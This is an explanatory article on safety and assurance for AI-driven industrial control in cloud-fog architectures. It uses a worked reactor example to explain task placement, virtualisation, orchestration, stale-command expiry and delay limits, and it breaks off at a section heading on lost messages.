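# Autonomous industrial control across cloud and fog: safety and assurance of AI-driven decisions

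## Industrial control, autonomy and the cloud-fog architecture

Industrial control uses instruments and computers to keep a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or papermaking, at the conditions its operators want. The hardware and software that do this are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from business computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A plant that controls its process with networked computers of this kind is an industrial cyber-physical system.

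For decades, most control software ran on dedicated machines in cabinets near the equipment. Companies are now moving parts of it to general-purpose servers, some on site and some in remote data centres, and letting artificial intelligence (AI) make more of the decisions. They hope for cheaper computing power, easier upgrades and fewer people in dangerous places. But a bad decision in a plant has physical consequences, and the old arrangement, though rigid, made it fairly easy to tell which machine performed each function.

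### One control loop

A stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat can be cooled by cold water flowing through a jacket around it. A sensor in the tank converts the temperature into an electrical signal. A controller compares the signal with the set-point (the temperature the operators want) and calculates how far to open the cooling valve. An actuator, usually a motor or an air-driven piston, moves the valve. When the tank is too hot, the valve opens further, more water flows and the temperature drops. The next sensor reading is lower, so the controller closes the valve a little. Gamer and Isaksson, in *Autonomous systems*, an opinion piece published by the automation company ABB in 2018, divide such a loop into sensing, analysing and acting. Their example is a motor that runs too fast until its controller reduces the current.

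In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs in a fixed, repeating cycle. Regularity matters as well as speed, because many control calculations assume that a known time has passed since the last reading.

Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many controllers, often across long distances, and sends set-points back to them. A distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job inside one large plant. Operators work with either through screens called human-machine interfaces. Even if every system above it stops, a PLC can normally keep its control loop running at the last set-point it received.

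The safety instrumented system is separate from the ordinary controller. It typically has its own sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. This automatic shutdown is called a trip, and for the tank it might mean stopping the feed of chemicals. Engineers keep the system separate because it has to protect against failures of the ordinary controller, among other things. If both relied on one temperature sensor and that sensor read low, the controller would cool too little and the trip would not occur. Safety integrity levels, from 1 to 4, grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail.

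### The ISA-95 and Purdue levels

A large plant may have thousands of loops, and around them scheduling, maintenance, purchasing and accounts. Engineers sort these functions with ISA-95, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), which builds on the older Purdue model. It has five levels. For the tank they look like this:

- Level 0 is the physical process, with its sensor and valve.
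- Level 1 is the PLC that regulates the temperature.
- Level 2 is the supervisory system from which an operator watches the tank and changes its set-point.
- Level 3 is the manufacturing execution system, which schedules and tracks the batches.
- Level 4 is enterprise resource planning, the business software for orders and stock.

Versions of the Purdue model used in security work often add a Level 5 for the wider corporate network.

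ISA says the standard defines the interface between control functions and the rest of the enterprise, beginning with the one between Levels 3 and 4. It also describes the layers as sets of activities that a company can apply regardless of technology. On that reading, a Level 1 function need not run on a Level 1 machine. Plants nevertheless came to run each level's functions on that level's machines. In *Cloud-Fog Automation*, Jin, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional pyramid as dividing communication, computing and control both logically and physically, with separate equipment at each level.

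*CRACI* (2025), a proposal for a cloud-native industrial architecture, blames the rigid top-down hierarchy for data silos, stores of information that other parts of the company cannot easily reach. These silos are an obstacle for an AI model that needs both raw valve positions from Level 0 and order data from Level 4. ISA (2025) announced a revised Part 1 of the ISA-95 standard in April of that year. In *The ISA-95 Part 1 Update*, Monchinski (2025) still regards the standard as a foundation for integration, but he notes that execution systems and historians (databases of plant readings) now run in the cloud, and that software now comes in containers, packages an engineer can start on any suitable server. Both sides keep the standard's list of functions, but the assumption about where each function runs has weakened.

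### From physical layers to movable functions

The loosening began at the top of the pyramid. Isaksson's conference talk *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (2019) showed the upper levels moving to the cloud and sketched a future system in which software would run on two cloud platforms, one on the site and a global one beyond the firewall. The lower levels were harder to move. *The FORA Fog Computing Platform for Industrial IoT* (2020) argued that cloud computing could not serve industrial OT at all, because it could not guarantee dependability, trustworthiness and timeliness. The cloud-based systems Monchinski describes show that this no longer holds for every level. The reasoning is still sound for a loop that must act within milliseconds, because a plant that uses a distant data centre does not control the network in between.

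The FORA team chose fog computing, which places computers called fog nodes on or near the site, between the field devices and the cloud. A fog node has far more capacity than a PLC and a much shorter path to field devices, such as valves, than a data centre has.

Jin, Yu, Kua and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud-Fog Automation*, joined the two and gave the combination its name. Their paper appeared online in May 2023, with Zhibo Pang, who also works at ABB, among its authors. Some plants had by then moved from ISA-95 to cloud automation, and the paper's proposal runs partly the other way: bring most computing and automation tasks "closer to the ground". It rests on three requirements, each of which contains the word deterministic, meaning that an engineer can state in advance the latest moment at which a result will arrive:

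- deterministic connectivity, so that messages arrive on time;
- deterministic networked computing, so that a shared server finishes its calculations on time;
- deterministic connected intelligence, which extends the demand to the intelligent functions that depend on both.

A network that delivers in 5 milliseconds on average but occasionally takes two seconds may still be useless for a fast control loop, so average latency is not enough to show whether a network is suitable.

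The 2025 paper, by an overlapping group that includes Pang, Kua, Quanyan Zhu and Karl H. Johansson, extends the idea by treating ISA-95 as what Jin and colleagues call a logical partitioning. The levels still describe what a function does, but they no longer determine where it runs. Temperature control of the tank remains a Level 1 function whether it runs on a PLC in a cabinet or on a virtual PLC, which is software on a fog node. Only the sensor and the valve have to stay where they are. An orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks to computers, can move a task when conditions change. If the network or a server fails or slows down, it moves time-critical tasks nearer to the equipment that produces and uses the data. The paper describes the result as physically distributed and logically centralised, meaning that the computers are in different places but engineers upgrade and reconfigure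 them as one system.

Cloud-fog automation is an architecture in which control, optimisation and AI tasks run on field devices, fog nodes and cloud servers and can move among them. To make it work, Jin and colleagues want engineers to design communication, computing and control together. Today a control engineer tends to take the network as given, and a network engineer tries to deliver every message equally well. Under joint design, the network would prioritise the messages that matter most to the process at that moment and waste no capacity on stale readings. The controller would adapt to the network's actual quality of service.

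The goal is an industrial system that runs itself entirely, which the paper calls a "future vision". The authors built a prototype with four uses, ranging from regulatory control to the navigation of mobile vehicles, but these "currently lack full autonomy". The paper says the prototype meets the stringent requirements of diverse industrial applications, but refers readers to a separate publication for the detailed results. Three of the seven authors have posts at ABB, Bosch or Intel, which sell equipment of this kind. None of this makes the architecture unsound, but the paper is best read as a research programme with a demonstration.

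The change also removes the fault isolation that the pyramid provided almost by accident. When each function had its own machine, a fault in the scheduling computer did not affect the PLC. Once scheduling, supervision and temperature control share a server, one fault can stop all three, so engineers have to design in the independence that came with separate machines.

### Levels of autonomy

The survey *Industrial autonomous systems* repeats an earlier complaint that autonomy has no widely accepted definition. Gamer and Isaksson start by defining autonomous systems as those that change their behavior in response to unanticipated events without manual intervention. An ordinary temperature loop does not qualify because it reacts only to the one kind of deviation its designers anticipated.

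ABB's proposal uses a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the car industry's scale for self-driving. Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German industry platform, published a version of ABB's scale, and *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, ZVEI, adopted that version. The ABB and ZVEI scales therefore express the same idea in different words. The table pairs ZVEI's account of the human role with Isaksson's account of the control room, applied to a single task, restarting the plant after a stop.

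| Level | Role of people (ZVEI) | Starting the plant (after Isaksson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full control, no assistance | Operators work every asset by hand |
| 1 | All decisions, with help on selected functions | Operators start the plant by hand; automatic loops hold it once it is steady |
| 2 | Full responsibility; people set some of the goals | The system assists the start-up; operators correct faults, with advice from software |
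| 3 | People confirm the solutions that the system recommends | The system runs the start-up on request and corrects known deviations |
| 4 | People supervise and can step in during emergencies | In certain situations the system has full control and corrects or avoids faults itself |
| 5 | Nobody need be present | The system handles every situation without supervision |

Gamer and Isaksson treat the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as the important one. Up to Level 2 a person stays in active control, but from Level 3 on that person has at most a passive role and may have to take over within seconds after being passive for hours.

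The levels are less distinct than the table suggests. Isaksson's general definition gives start-up on request as an example of Level 2, but his control-room column puts it at Level 3. One real system that could be classed at either level is the "one button start-up" that ABB built for Aasta Hansteen, a gas field 300 km off the Norwegian coast. Isaksson and Gamer report in *Autonomous systems – five years on* that it saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. They write that the key was to automate what supplier and customer had learned over many years of running such platforms.

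*Achieving Autonomous Operations*, a 2025 paper by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer from the user associations WIB and NAMUR, uses a different scale from Isaksson's. Its example is an imagined chemical plant that starts at Level 2, with traditional control and operators who watch and intervene. On Isaksson's scale, that plant would be at about Level 1. It reaches Level 3 when the company adds control that uses a process model to predict deviations, and Level 4 when the software recognises states such as start-up and shutdown and responds to each. At Level 5, the control loops also adjust themselves, and the plant can lose a key instrument and keep running until the next planned shutdown, though people still come in for maintenance. A buyer therefore needs to know which scale a supplier is using to understand a promise of "Level 4".

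None of the steps in that example requires machine learning. Gamer and Isaksson also separate autonomy from AI in principle, treating autonomy as the goal and AI as one means of achieving it, whereas ZVEI's level definitions assume that a plant uses AI. The distinction matters for safety because a plant can be highly autonomous using conventional software that engineers can inspect line by line, while another can use a great deal of AI that only gives advice.

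How quickly plants will reach higher levels of autonomy is open to dispute. Isaksson noted in 2019 that a driver manages speed and lane position, while control-room operators manage dozens to hundreds of set-points and cannot easily switch from one plant to another. In 2024, he and Gamer thought some industrial uses might reach wide application of Level 4 or 5 before cars did, a forecast in which ABB has an interest. Their reasons were that plants and mines are fenced off and that staff there have safety training.

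### Where AI sits today

Government guidance gives a more sober picture. On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published "Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology" with seven partner agencies. The guidance includes a table of AI uses by Purdue level, condensed here.

| Level | Example AI uses |
|---|---|
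| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
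| 4 and 5, business networks | AI agents and language models improve workflows; other AI analyses plant and business data and detects threats |

According to the joint guidance, predictive machine learning is typical of Levels 0 to 3, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typical of Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In most of the table's entries, a person reads an alert or a recommendation, which is Level 1 autonomy on the ABB scale. The exceptions are load balancing and holding a safe state, which affect the process directly at the local controllers. For these, the agencies envisage small models trained beforehand. The table includes both established and potential uses and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

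The agencies also define "AI" more broadly than most readers would, including ladder logic (the conventional way to program PLCs) and even some safety instrumented systems. Their advice, however, is mainly about machine learning, language models and agents.

### The example reactor

An invented reactor, a simplified version of the stirred tank, makes it possible to put numbers on these matters. One equation describes it:

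x′ = x/60 − c + w

Here x is the temperature in °C above the target, and x′ is the rate at which x changes, in °C per second. The normal flow of cooling water removes exactly the heat the reaction produces at the target temperature, and c is any extra cooling, from 0 to 0.25 °C per second. The last term, w, stands for disturbances such as a warmer feed, which can add at most 0.05 °C per second. An alarm sounds at x = 5, and the safety instrumented system trips the reactor at x = 10.

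The term x/60 is the dangerous one, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, which makes it hotter still. With no extra cooling and no disturbance, a deviation of 1 °C doubles about every 42 seconds. It reaches the alarm after 97 seconds and the trip after 138.

A simple controller can prevent this with the law c = 0.05x, which adds 0.05 °C per second of cooling for every degree above target. Each degree also brings 1/60, or about 0.017, of extra heating, so the net effect is a pull back towards the target of about 0.033 per degree. Under a constant full disturbance the temperature stops rising where pull and push are equal:

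0.05x − x/60 = 0.05, which gives x = 1.5 °C

The reactor comes within 5 per cent of that value in a minute and a half and stays there, well short of the alarm. A steeper law, c = 0.1x, would reduce the offset to 0.6 °C, at least when readings and commands travel without delay.

Software cannot change two physical limits. The law c = 0.05x reaches the maximum of 0.25 at x = 5, and fully open cooling can outweigh the reaction plus the worst disturbance only below 12 °C. Past that point, no controller is guaranteed to bring the temperature back, so the system trips at 10 °C.

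The other limit is at the bottom of the range. If the reactor were slightly too cold, the control law would produce a negative c and the valve would start to reduce the normal flow. A mechanical stop on the valve prevents it from closing that far. The worst that a broken PLC, a badly trained model or an intruder can do through this valve is therefore to set c to zero. The reactor can still run away at the speeds just given, but no command can remove the normal cooling.

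### Reliability, functional safety, security and assurance

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and the reactor shows how far apart they can be.

Reliability is the ability to keep performing a function without failing. A fog node that calculates c in every cycle for ten years is extremely reliable. But if somebody has typed the law as c = 0.01x, the reactor still runs away, because each degree adds more heating than cooling.

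Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The trip at 10 °C is an example, since it protects people near the tank only if the sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve all work when needed. The metal stop on the cooling valve also protects them, but it doesn't rely on a control system, so it is part of physical safety but not functional safety. Safety is also different from reliability, since a trip that shuts the plant down every week for no reason may be safe but is unreliable.

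Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that handle it. An intruder who replaces the temperature signal with a constant zero violates its integrity. The controller then calculates c = 0, as its program requires, and the reactor heats up although no component has failed. The attack ends in a shutdown if the trip has its own sensor that the intruder cannot reach, but it may end in an accident if the trip and the controller share a signal.

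Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true, based on evidence that someone other than the builder can examine. Evidence that the trip works might be dated records of every test in which technicians fed the logic unit a false reading of 10 °C and timed the shut-off valve. Without such records, an inspector has to rely on what the operator says, even if the trip works.

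## How decisions are divided among device, fog node and cloud

When every control function had its own machine, buying the equipment settled where the function would run. In cloud-fog automation, an engineer or an orchestrator chooses where each task runs and can move it later. The task's location determines how old its data are when it uses them, which failures can stop it and which other programs can interfere with it.

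Computers near the process respond sooner, while those further away have more data and processing power. *Distributing Intelligence among Cloud, Fog and Edge in Industrial Cyber-physical Systems* (Queiroz, Leitão and colleagues, 2019) divides decisions accordingly. A field device such as a PLC gives very fast but simple answers from a few local signals. A fog node combines many local sources in near real time, and the cloud takes longer to search a huge store of plant and business data for the best solution. The paper proposes training machine-learning models in the cloud and running them closer to the process, because using a trained model only requires evaluating a set of rules or equations. *Virtualized Control over Fog* (2017) divides drone control similarly, with path planning in the cloud, trajectory tracking on fog nodes and velocity control probably on the drone itself.

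### Placement as an optimisation problem

For a particular task, an engineer can turn this rough division into a calculation. The aim is to run all the tasks at the lowest total cost, provided that each one meets its requirements. The deadline covers the whole trip from the process and back:

sensing + sending + computing + returning ≤ deadline

A place also has to satisfy three other conditions:

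- Availability: the computer and every link on the path must work for the required share of the time.
- Isolation: no less critical task in the same place may delay or corrupt this one.
- Capacity: the tasks in one place must not need more processor time or memory than it has.

The times in the sum have to be worst cases, and a worst case means little without a probability. In *Communication-Computing-Control Co-Design for the Cloud Fog Automation*, a talk that gives the ABB researcher's personal views, Pang (2023) insists that engineers define the two together. A link that carries 62.5 messages a second and delivers 99.999 per cent of them on time still delivers one late about every 27 minutes. As a rule of thumb, Pang says each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so a stricter requirement also changes the costs in the calculation.

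Where a task runs depends on what the engineer minimises. According to *Application Component Placement in NFV-based Hybrid Cloud/Fog Systems* (2018), minimising cost favours the cloud and minimising completion time favours the fog. If the engineer minimises cost subject to a deadline, a task goes to the cheapest place that can meet the deadline, even if a faster one is available.

There are only 27 ways to assign three tasks to three places, but 10⁴⁰ ways to assign 40 tasks to ten places. Jin and colleagues note that a closely related problem, fitting virtual networks onto shared hardware, is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best answer in every large case. Practical software therefore looks for a good arrangement rather than the best one. A plant can tolerate an arrangement that is slightly worse than the best, and a program can quickly check whether a proposed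 one meets all the conditions.

### An example with three tasks

All the tasks and figures in this example are invented. A robot-axis task calculates the next position for one joint of a robot arm, and the answer must reach the motor drive within 50 milliseconds of the measurement. A furnace optimiser has 60 seconds to recalculate the furnace's temperature set-point. A retraining task has 24 hours to update the optimiser's model. The table gives the worst-case total time and the monthly cost on the device, on the fog node and in the cloud.

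| Task and deadline | Device | Fog node | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot axis, 50 ms | 16 ms, €40 | 24 ms, €25 | 126 ms, €15 |
| Furnace optimiser, 60 s | 400 s, €40 | 25 s, €60 | 10 s, €20 |
| Retraining, 24 h | not enough memory | 60 h, €150 | 9 h, €50 |

With the fog node, the robot axis needs 4 ms for sensing, 8 ms for sending the data, 4 ms for computing and 8 ms for the return, a total of 24 ms. The cloud computes the answer in 2 ms, but sending data each way can take 60 ms. Even with an infinitely fast server, the answer could take 124 ms to arrive, so a better data centre would not make the cloud fast enough. The device and the fog node are both fast enough, and the fog node is cheaper.

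A 50 ms deadline suits a position command but is too long for some other functions in a robot. O'Reilly's *The Cloud Continuum and Industry 4.0* states that automated manufacturing needs latencies of tens of milliseconds for mechanical applications and 1 ms for electrical devices. The loop that regulates the robot's motor current would therefore stay in the drive.

The furnace optimiser can run on the fog node or in the cloud, where it costs a third as much. Retraining fits only in the cloud. The cheapest arrangement that meets all the deadlines costs €95 a month.

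If the furnace optimiser must keep working when the plant loses its internet link, it has to move to the fog node, which raises the total to €135. Cuadra, Hurtado and colleagues (2024) describe the cloud as offering functions similar to the fog's, but on external servers that a plant can reach only through the internet. Retraining can stay in the cloud because it can wait up to 15 hours, and in a longer outage the optimiser continues with its old model. A copy of that model must already be on the fog node, along with anything else the optimiser needs to run, such as a licence check or a login service.

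An availability percentage would have been a poor way to express this requirement because it does not show how long each interruption lasts. If the link works 99.5 per cent of the time, the cloud service works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the optimiser is unavailable for a little over two days a year. A furnace might tolerate that as forty interruptions of about an hour and a quarter each, but not as a single interruption of more than fifty hours.

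In simulations of a drone following a trajectory, *Virtualized Control over Fog* found that latency was more critical than reliability for virtual controllers on fog nodes, which makes sense because a drone must continually correct its course. The furnace optimiser has 35 seconds to spare on the fog node and 50 in the cloud, so losing the connection is a far bigger problem for that task than a delay.

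### Separation in time and memory

After the move, the furnace optimiser shares a computer with the robot axis. The optimiser computes for 20 seconds at a time, while the robot task can tolerate a delay of only 26 ms. If the optimiser occupies the processor and delays the robot task by 30 ms, the robot's response arrives after 54 ms and misses its deadline, even though neither program contains an error.

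Separation in time keeps other tasks on the fog node from delaying the robot task. The node gives the robot task its own processor core, or a fixed slot in each cycle that no other task can use. A reserved core may still not be enough, because cores usually share some fast memory and the connection to main memory, so heavy use by other cores can slow the robot task. Engineers have to include this delay in the task's worst-case computing time.

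Separation in memory prevents a programming error in the optimiser from overwriting the robot's target position. To enforce it, the hardware must block each task from memory outside its own area. Without both kinds of separation, an error in the optimiser could disturb the robot, so engineers would have to examine the optimiser as strictly as the robot task and repeat the examination after each of its frequent updates.

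### Virtual PLCs, containers and hypervisors

Virtualisation divides a computer so that each program runs as if it had the hardware to itself. The two common methods are virtual machines and containers. Each virtual machine contains a complete operating system, and a program called a hypervisor shares the hardware among several of them. Containers are lighter. They keep programs apart but share one operating system kernel, the core part that manages the processor and memory. This lets them start and stop quickly, but a fault in the kernel can affect every container on the server.

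Jin and colleagues review experiments in which Docker, a container system, met the soft real-time requirements of industrial automation. "Soft" means that an occasional late answer lowers quality but does no serious damage. Soft real-time performance may be enough for the furnace optimiser, but a robot that shares its workspace with people needs a stronger timing guarantee.

A virtual PLC still needs an interface to the input and output modules, the electronics that connect it to sensors and valves. Virtual PLCs appeal to plants because one server can replace several cabinets, and the same control software can work with modules from different manufacturers. In one set of experiments in the review, a virtual PLC could communicate as fast as a physical one, but its networking software could add random delays similar to jitter.

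Real-time hypervisors control timing by giving each virtual machine a budget of processor time. They can allocate hardware dynamically, as each virtual machine needs it, or statically, with each virtual resource tied to a fixed physical one. Static allocation wastes capacity when a task is idle, but it adds less overhead and is more robust to failures and configuration mistakes, so engineers often choose it for safety-critical tasks.

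Cloud-fog automation is meant to let tasks move between machines, but the best-understood way to make a task predictable is to fix it to particular hardware. Jin and colleagues say that, despite progress, typical uses of deterministic virtualisation are still self-contained and static. A cautious engineer could keep control of the robot axis on a reserved core and let the orchestrator move only the optimiser, though this would sacrifice some flexibility.

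### How the orchestrator works

An orchestrator needs an accurate description of every task and every computer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Fog Computing* (2017) reviews one architecture in which a repository lists the capabilities of each node, a deployer places applications in the cloud or the fog, and an orchestrator manages the flow of work between the parts of each application. Industrial writers usually call the whole arrangement an orchestrator. The survey criticises the design because its creators do not explain how the repository describes a node. This gap matters in practice because the software cannot check the isolation condition if the entry for a fog node gives its memory but not whether it can reserve a core.

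For the furnace optimiser, an engineer would write a file listing the 60-second deadline, the processor time and memory the task needs, its connection to the furnace PLC and the requirement to run without the internet. The orchestrator rules out every location that fails a condition, chooses the cheapest of the rest, copies the container there and starts it. It then checks regularly that the task responds and that the node still has enough capacity. Kubernetes, a common orchestrator for business software, can do much of this, and Jin and colleagues cite experiments that found such tools feasible in industrial systems. But they also say that hypervisors, containers and orchestration tools need a new approach before they can coordinate the timing of tasks and networks as closely as industrial control requires.

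Sometimes the orchestrator has to move a task that is working normally, for example because technicians want to update a fog node. An optimiser that starts afresh for each calculation is easy to move. Many controllers are harder to move because they add up past errors and use the total in the next command. A new copy that started from zero could make the valve jump. The orchestrator therefore starts the new copy, transfers the accumulated values and runs both copies while only the old one controls the valve. When their outputs agree, the new copy takes over between two cycles and the old one stops. After a sudden failure, the old copy may be gone, which makes the move much harder.

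Control software is easier to divide among device, fog node and cloud if it comes in pieces that can move separately. The international standard IEC 61499 describes such pieces as function blocks, which have defined inputs and outputs and which engineers connect to form an application. Jin and colleagues review research that matches these blocks to microservices, small programs that usually run in containers and that engineers can update one at a time.

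### The prototype's four uses

The prototype that Jin and colleagues built has these four uses:

- Regulatory control manages the motion of machines in time-critical operations such as continuous production.
- Remote operation lets a person control equipment from outside a dangerous area, with software controllers on a virtualised server.
- Safety coordination uses a central program to order the movements of several robots so that they do not collide.
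- Mobile navigation guides vehicles across large maps with the help of controllers on nearby servers.

The consequences of poor timing depend on the task. In regulatory control, an unstable virtual controller may spoil a product or stop the line. In remote operation, the machine's action may no longer match the operator's command. Safety coordination needs the most caution because a late position report can cause a collision.

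Lyu, Yan, Zhang, Pang, Yang and Isaksson report the prototype's results in a separate paper. In a 2023 talk, Pang covers the same four applications, with motion control in place of regulatory control, and reports measurements of their underlying technology.

On a server with free virtualisation software and a real-time version of Linux, the operating system added delays of around 100 microseconds. Pang concludes that real-time hypervisors are mature enough for applications at the 10 ms level. However, when control runs in 16 ms cycles, a task that finishes one microsecond late has to wait for the next cycle, which adds 16 ms to the control delay.

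Another test used a ball and beam, a standard laboratory rig in which a controller tilts a beam to keep a rolling ball in position. The researchers gave the controller a method that accounts for latency. Pang reports that the controller's accuracy then looked the same over Ethernet, 5G and Wi-Fi 6, with or without a virtualised server. The talk gives no error figures for this comparison, so it supports the claim that the method works on the rig but doesn't establish precisely how well.

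In February 2022, the group connected an ABB PLC to a motor drive through commercial 5G equipment. The test ran for 112 hours in an office building, over at most 10 metres with no obstructions. Pang judged that such a link could support a control loop with a cycle time of about 200 ms, but that field tests were still necessary. The robot axis in the example has a deadline of 50 ms, so it would need a better connection.

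The equipment followed an early version of the 5G standard. A later version defines how to connect 5G to time-sensitive networking, a set of standards that gives urgent messages priority and a guaranteed maximum delay. The 2022 result is therefore not a limit of 5G in general. However, *5G/6G for industrial control systems* (Pang, May 2024) still listed latency, reliability, compatibility with industrial Ethernet and functional safety among the gaps.

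These measurements cover a server, a radio link and one laboratory rig. They make the architecture plausible for moderately fast control, but they don't show that one shared platform can run all four uses at once in a working plant.

### CFTel, a proposal for remote robots

*CFTel* (Tran, Kua and colleagues, 2025) applies cloud-fog automation to telerobotics, the control of robots from a distance. In this architecture, the cloud trains AI models and coordinates groups of robots. An edge layer, made up of what other authors call fog nodes, runs trained models for tasks such as path planning and quality inspection. Each robot keeps its fastest control functions on board, so it depends less on the layers above. The proposal also moves time-sensitive PLC functions to the edge layer, where an AI model could execute the control logic. Tran and colleagues warn that engineers would have to carefully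 validate any old PLC code converted in this way.

The paper reviews technologies and proposes a design, but reports no experiment. It gives a latency of 5 to 10 ms for CFTel, compared with 50 to 100 ms for conventional cloud-based telerobotics. It cites a table for these figures, but the table describes latency only as high or lower. Tran and colleagues suggest using network simulation to test the advantages they expect.

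Some timing claims are also hard to reconcile. The edge layer is supposed to respond in less than a millisecond over networks that include 5G, yet the paper puts the latency of 5G alone at about 1 ms. The division into layers is sensible and close to the one Queiroz and colleagues described, but an engineer who needs a value for the deadline calculation should treat 5 to 10 ms as a target not yet confirmed for this design.

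### When two programs control the same result

Two programs can work against each other even when both are well placed. Suppose steel passes through the hypothetical furnace on a conveyor, with the furnace optimiser setting the temperature and another program setting the conveyor speed. The two set-points are coupled because the steel comes out hotter if the furnace is hotter or the conveyor is slower.

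One day the steel comes out 20 °C too cold. Both programs each correct the full error, so the next steel comes out 20 °C too hot. They both correct again, and the steel is once more 20 °C too cold.

Testing each program alone would not reveal the problem. If a program corrects k times the error in each round, the remaining error is 1 − k times the old one, so it shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. When both programs act together, the factor becomes 1 − 2k, and the error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 1. Suppose each program has a slightly wrong model and uses k = 1.2. If the steel starts 20 °C too cold, either program alone would make it 4 °C too hot, then less than 1 °C too cold. Together they would make it 28 °C too hot, then 39 °C too cold, then 55 °C too hot.

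Engineers can prevent this oscillation by running the two programs at different intervals. If the conveyor program acts every minute and the furnace optimiser every twenty minutes, the conveyor program will have corrected almost all of the error by the time the optimiser reads it, provided that the steel responds within a minute. This fits the usual division between a fast fog node and a slower cloud, but each task's description has to include its interval. Otherwise somebody could move the optimiser to a faster server, shorten its interval to use the extra computing power and bring the oscillation back.

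Another remedy is to give each variable a single owner. Each set-point in the example already has one, but the programs conflict because both try to control the temperature of the steel. Ownership therefore has to cover results as well as set-points. The plant could make the conveyor program responsible for the steel temperature and let the furnace optimiser save fuel within agreed limits, or replace the two programs with one that calculates both set-points together.

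The PLC should accept a new set-point only from the program that owns it. Other programs can send the owner a request. When the orchestrator moves an owner to another server, two copies of it may briefly send commands at the same time. If each move gives the new copy a higher number, the PLC can reject commands from any copy with a lower number.

Queiroz and colleagues favour a more flexible approach, in which software agents make decisions together. They acknowledge that such systems usually cannot meet hard real-time limits, where a late answer counts as a failure, and they say in general terms that the agents must respect rules and constraints. Negotiation may work for production schedules, where a few seconds don't matter, but a PLC that has to choose between two conflicting valve commands needs a fixed rule.

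### Decisions based on old data

A single owner can still make a bad decision if its data are out of date. In the example reactor, suppose a cloud service sets the extra cooling c directly. It reads a temperature 1 °C above target and sends c = 1/60, exactly enough to balance the extra heat at that temperature. Immediately after the reading, the largest possible disturbance begins, and the connection slows down so much that no new command arrives. The temperature t seconds after the reading is then

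x = 1 + 3(e^(t/60) − 1)

The reactor reaches its alarm limit after 51 seconds and its trip limit after 83, even though the command was correct when the cloud calculated it and the valve carried it out as instructed.

An expiry time limits the damage. If the command is valid for 10 seconds after the reading, the PLC discards it when the temperature has risen to only about 1.5 °C. The PLC then returns to its own control law, c = 0.05x, which holds the reactor at 1.5 °C against the full disturbance. With an expiry time of 30 seconds, the PLC would take over at 2.9 °C, which is still below the alarm but leaves less room for a further fault.

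The expiry time must run from the sensor reading, not from when the cloud sends the command, because the data also age while they wait for the network or the server. Jin and colleagues review several ways to measure this aging. Age of information measures how old the data are, and age of loop covers the whole path from sensor to controller to actuator. Urgency of information counts the data's age more heavily when the process is near a limit. For the reactor, that would mean a long expiry time near the target and a short one near the alarm. Most research on this kind of communication still relies on simulation or mathematical analysis, so a plant that adopted a variable expiry time would have to test it on its own equipment.

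Expiry times can also fail if the clocks disagree. If the PLC's clock is 20 seconds behind the clock that stamped the reading, the PLC will accept a command for 30 seconds when it was meant to expire after 10. This can happen on some networks. The 5G equipment in Pang's 2022 test, for example, had no signalling to synchronise the clocks of connected devices. A simple solution is for the PLC to stamp each reading itself and for the cloud service to return that stamp with its command. The PLC then measures the command's age using only its own clock.

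## Delay, lost messages and outages in the control loop

An expiry time stops a PLC from using a command that is far too old. A loop can still fail when every command arrives and is only moderately late, because the controller keeps responding to an out-of-date reactor temperature.

### How delay destabilises a loop

Suppose the cooling law for the example reactor runs in the cloud, and τ seconds pass between each reading and the valve movement that it causes. Small deviations from the resting temperature then follow

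x′ = ax − kx(t − τ)

Here a is the rate at which the heating reinforces itself, 1/60 per second, and k is the strength of the control law, 0.05 per second. The term x(t − τ) is the deviation τ seconds ago. While the temperature climbs, the old reading is too low, so the valve opens too little. After the peak, the old reading is too high, so the valve stays open too far and the temperature falls below its resting point.

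With a short delay, these swings die away. With a long one, each swing is larger than the last. At the boundary the swings keep a constant size, so x behaves like cos ωt, where ω sets their speed. Substituting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

a = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ

Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the first condition alone gives ωτ = arccos(a/k). The delay limit is therefore

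τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

The formula applies only when k is greater than a, because a weaker control law could not stabilize the reactor even without delay. For the reactor, a/k is 1/3 and the delay limit is 1.231/0.0471, or about 26 seconds.

A sensible engineer would keep the delay well below that. If the full disturbance begins while the reactor is at its target temperature, a delay below about 8 seconds lets the temperature settle 1.5 °C from the target without overshooting. With a delay of 26 seconds, the temperature swings between roughly 0 and 3 °C from the target for as long as the disturbance lasts. With 40 seconds, the first swing reaches 5.2 °C and sets off the alarm.

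The steeper law c = 0.1x holds the reactor closer to its target but lowers the delay limit to 14 seconds. A gentler law tolerates more delay, but never more than 1/a, which is 60 seconds here.

If a process is 600 times faster, with a = 10 and k = 30 per second, the delay limit shrinks by the same factor, to about 44 ms. A 15 cm pencil balanced on its point begins to fall at about this speed. A 100 ms round trip to a data centre is more than double this limit but only 0.4 per cent of the reactor's, so delay alone does not rule out the cloud for slow processes.

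The formula assumes a constant delay, and τ includes every delay between the process and its response. A valve that takes six seconds to move uses up six of the reactor's 26 seconds before the network adds any delay.

### Lost messages

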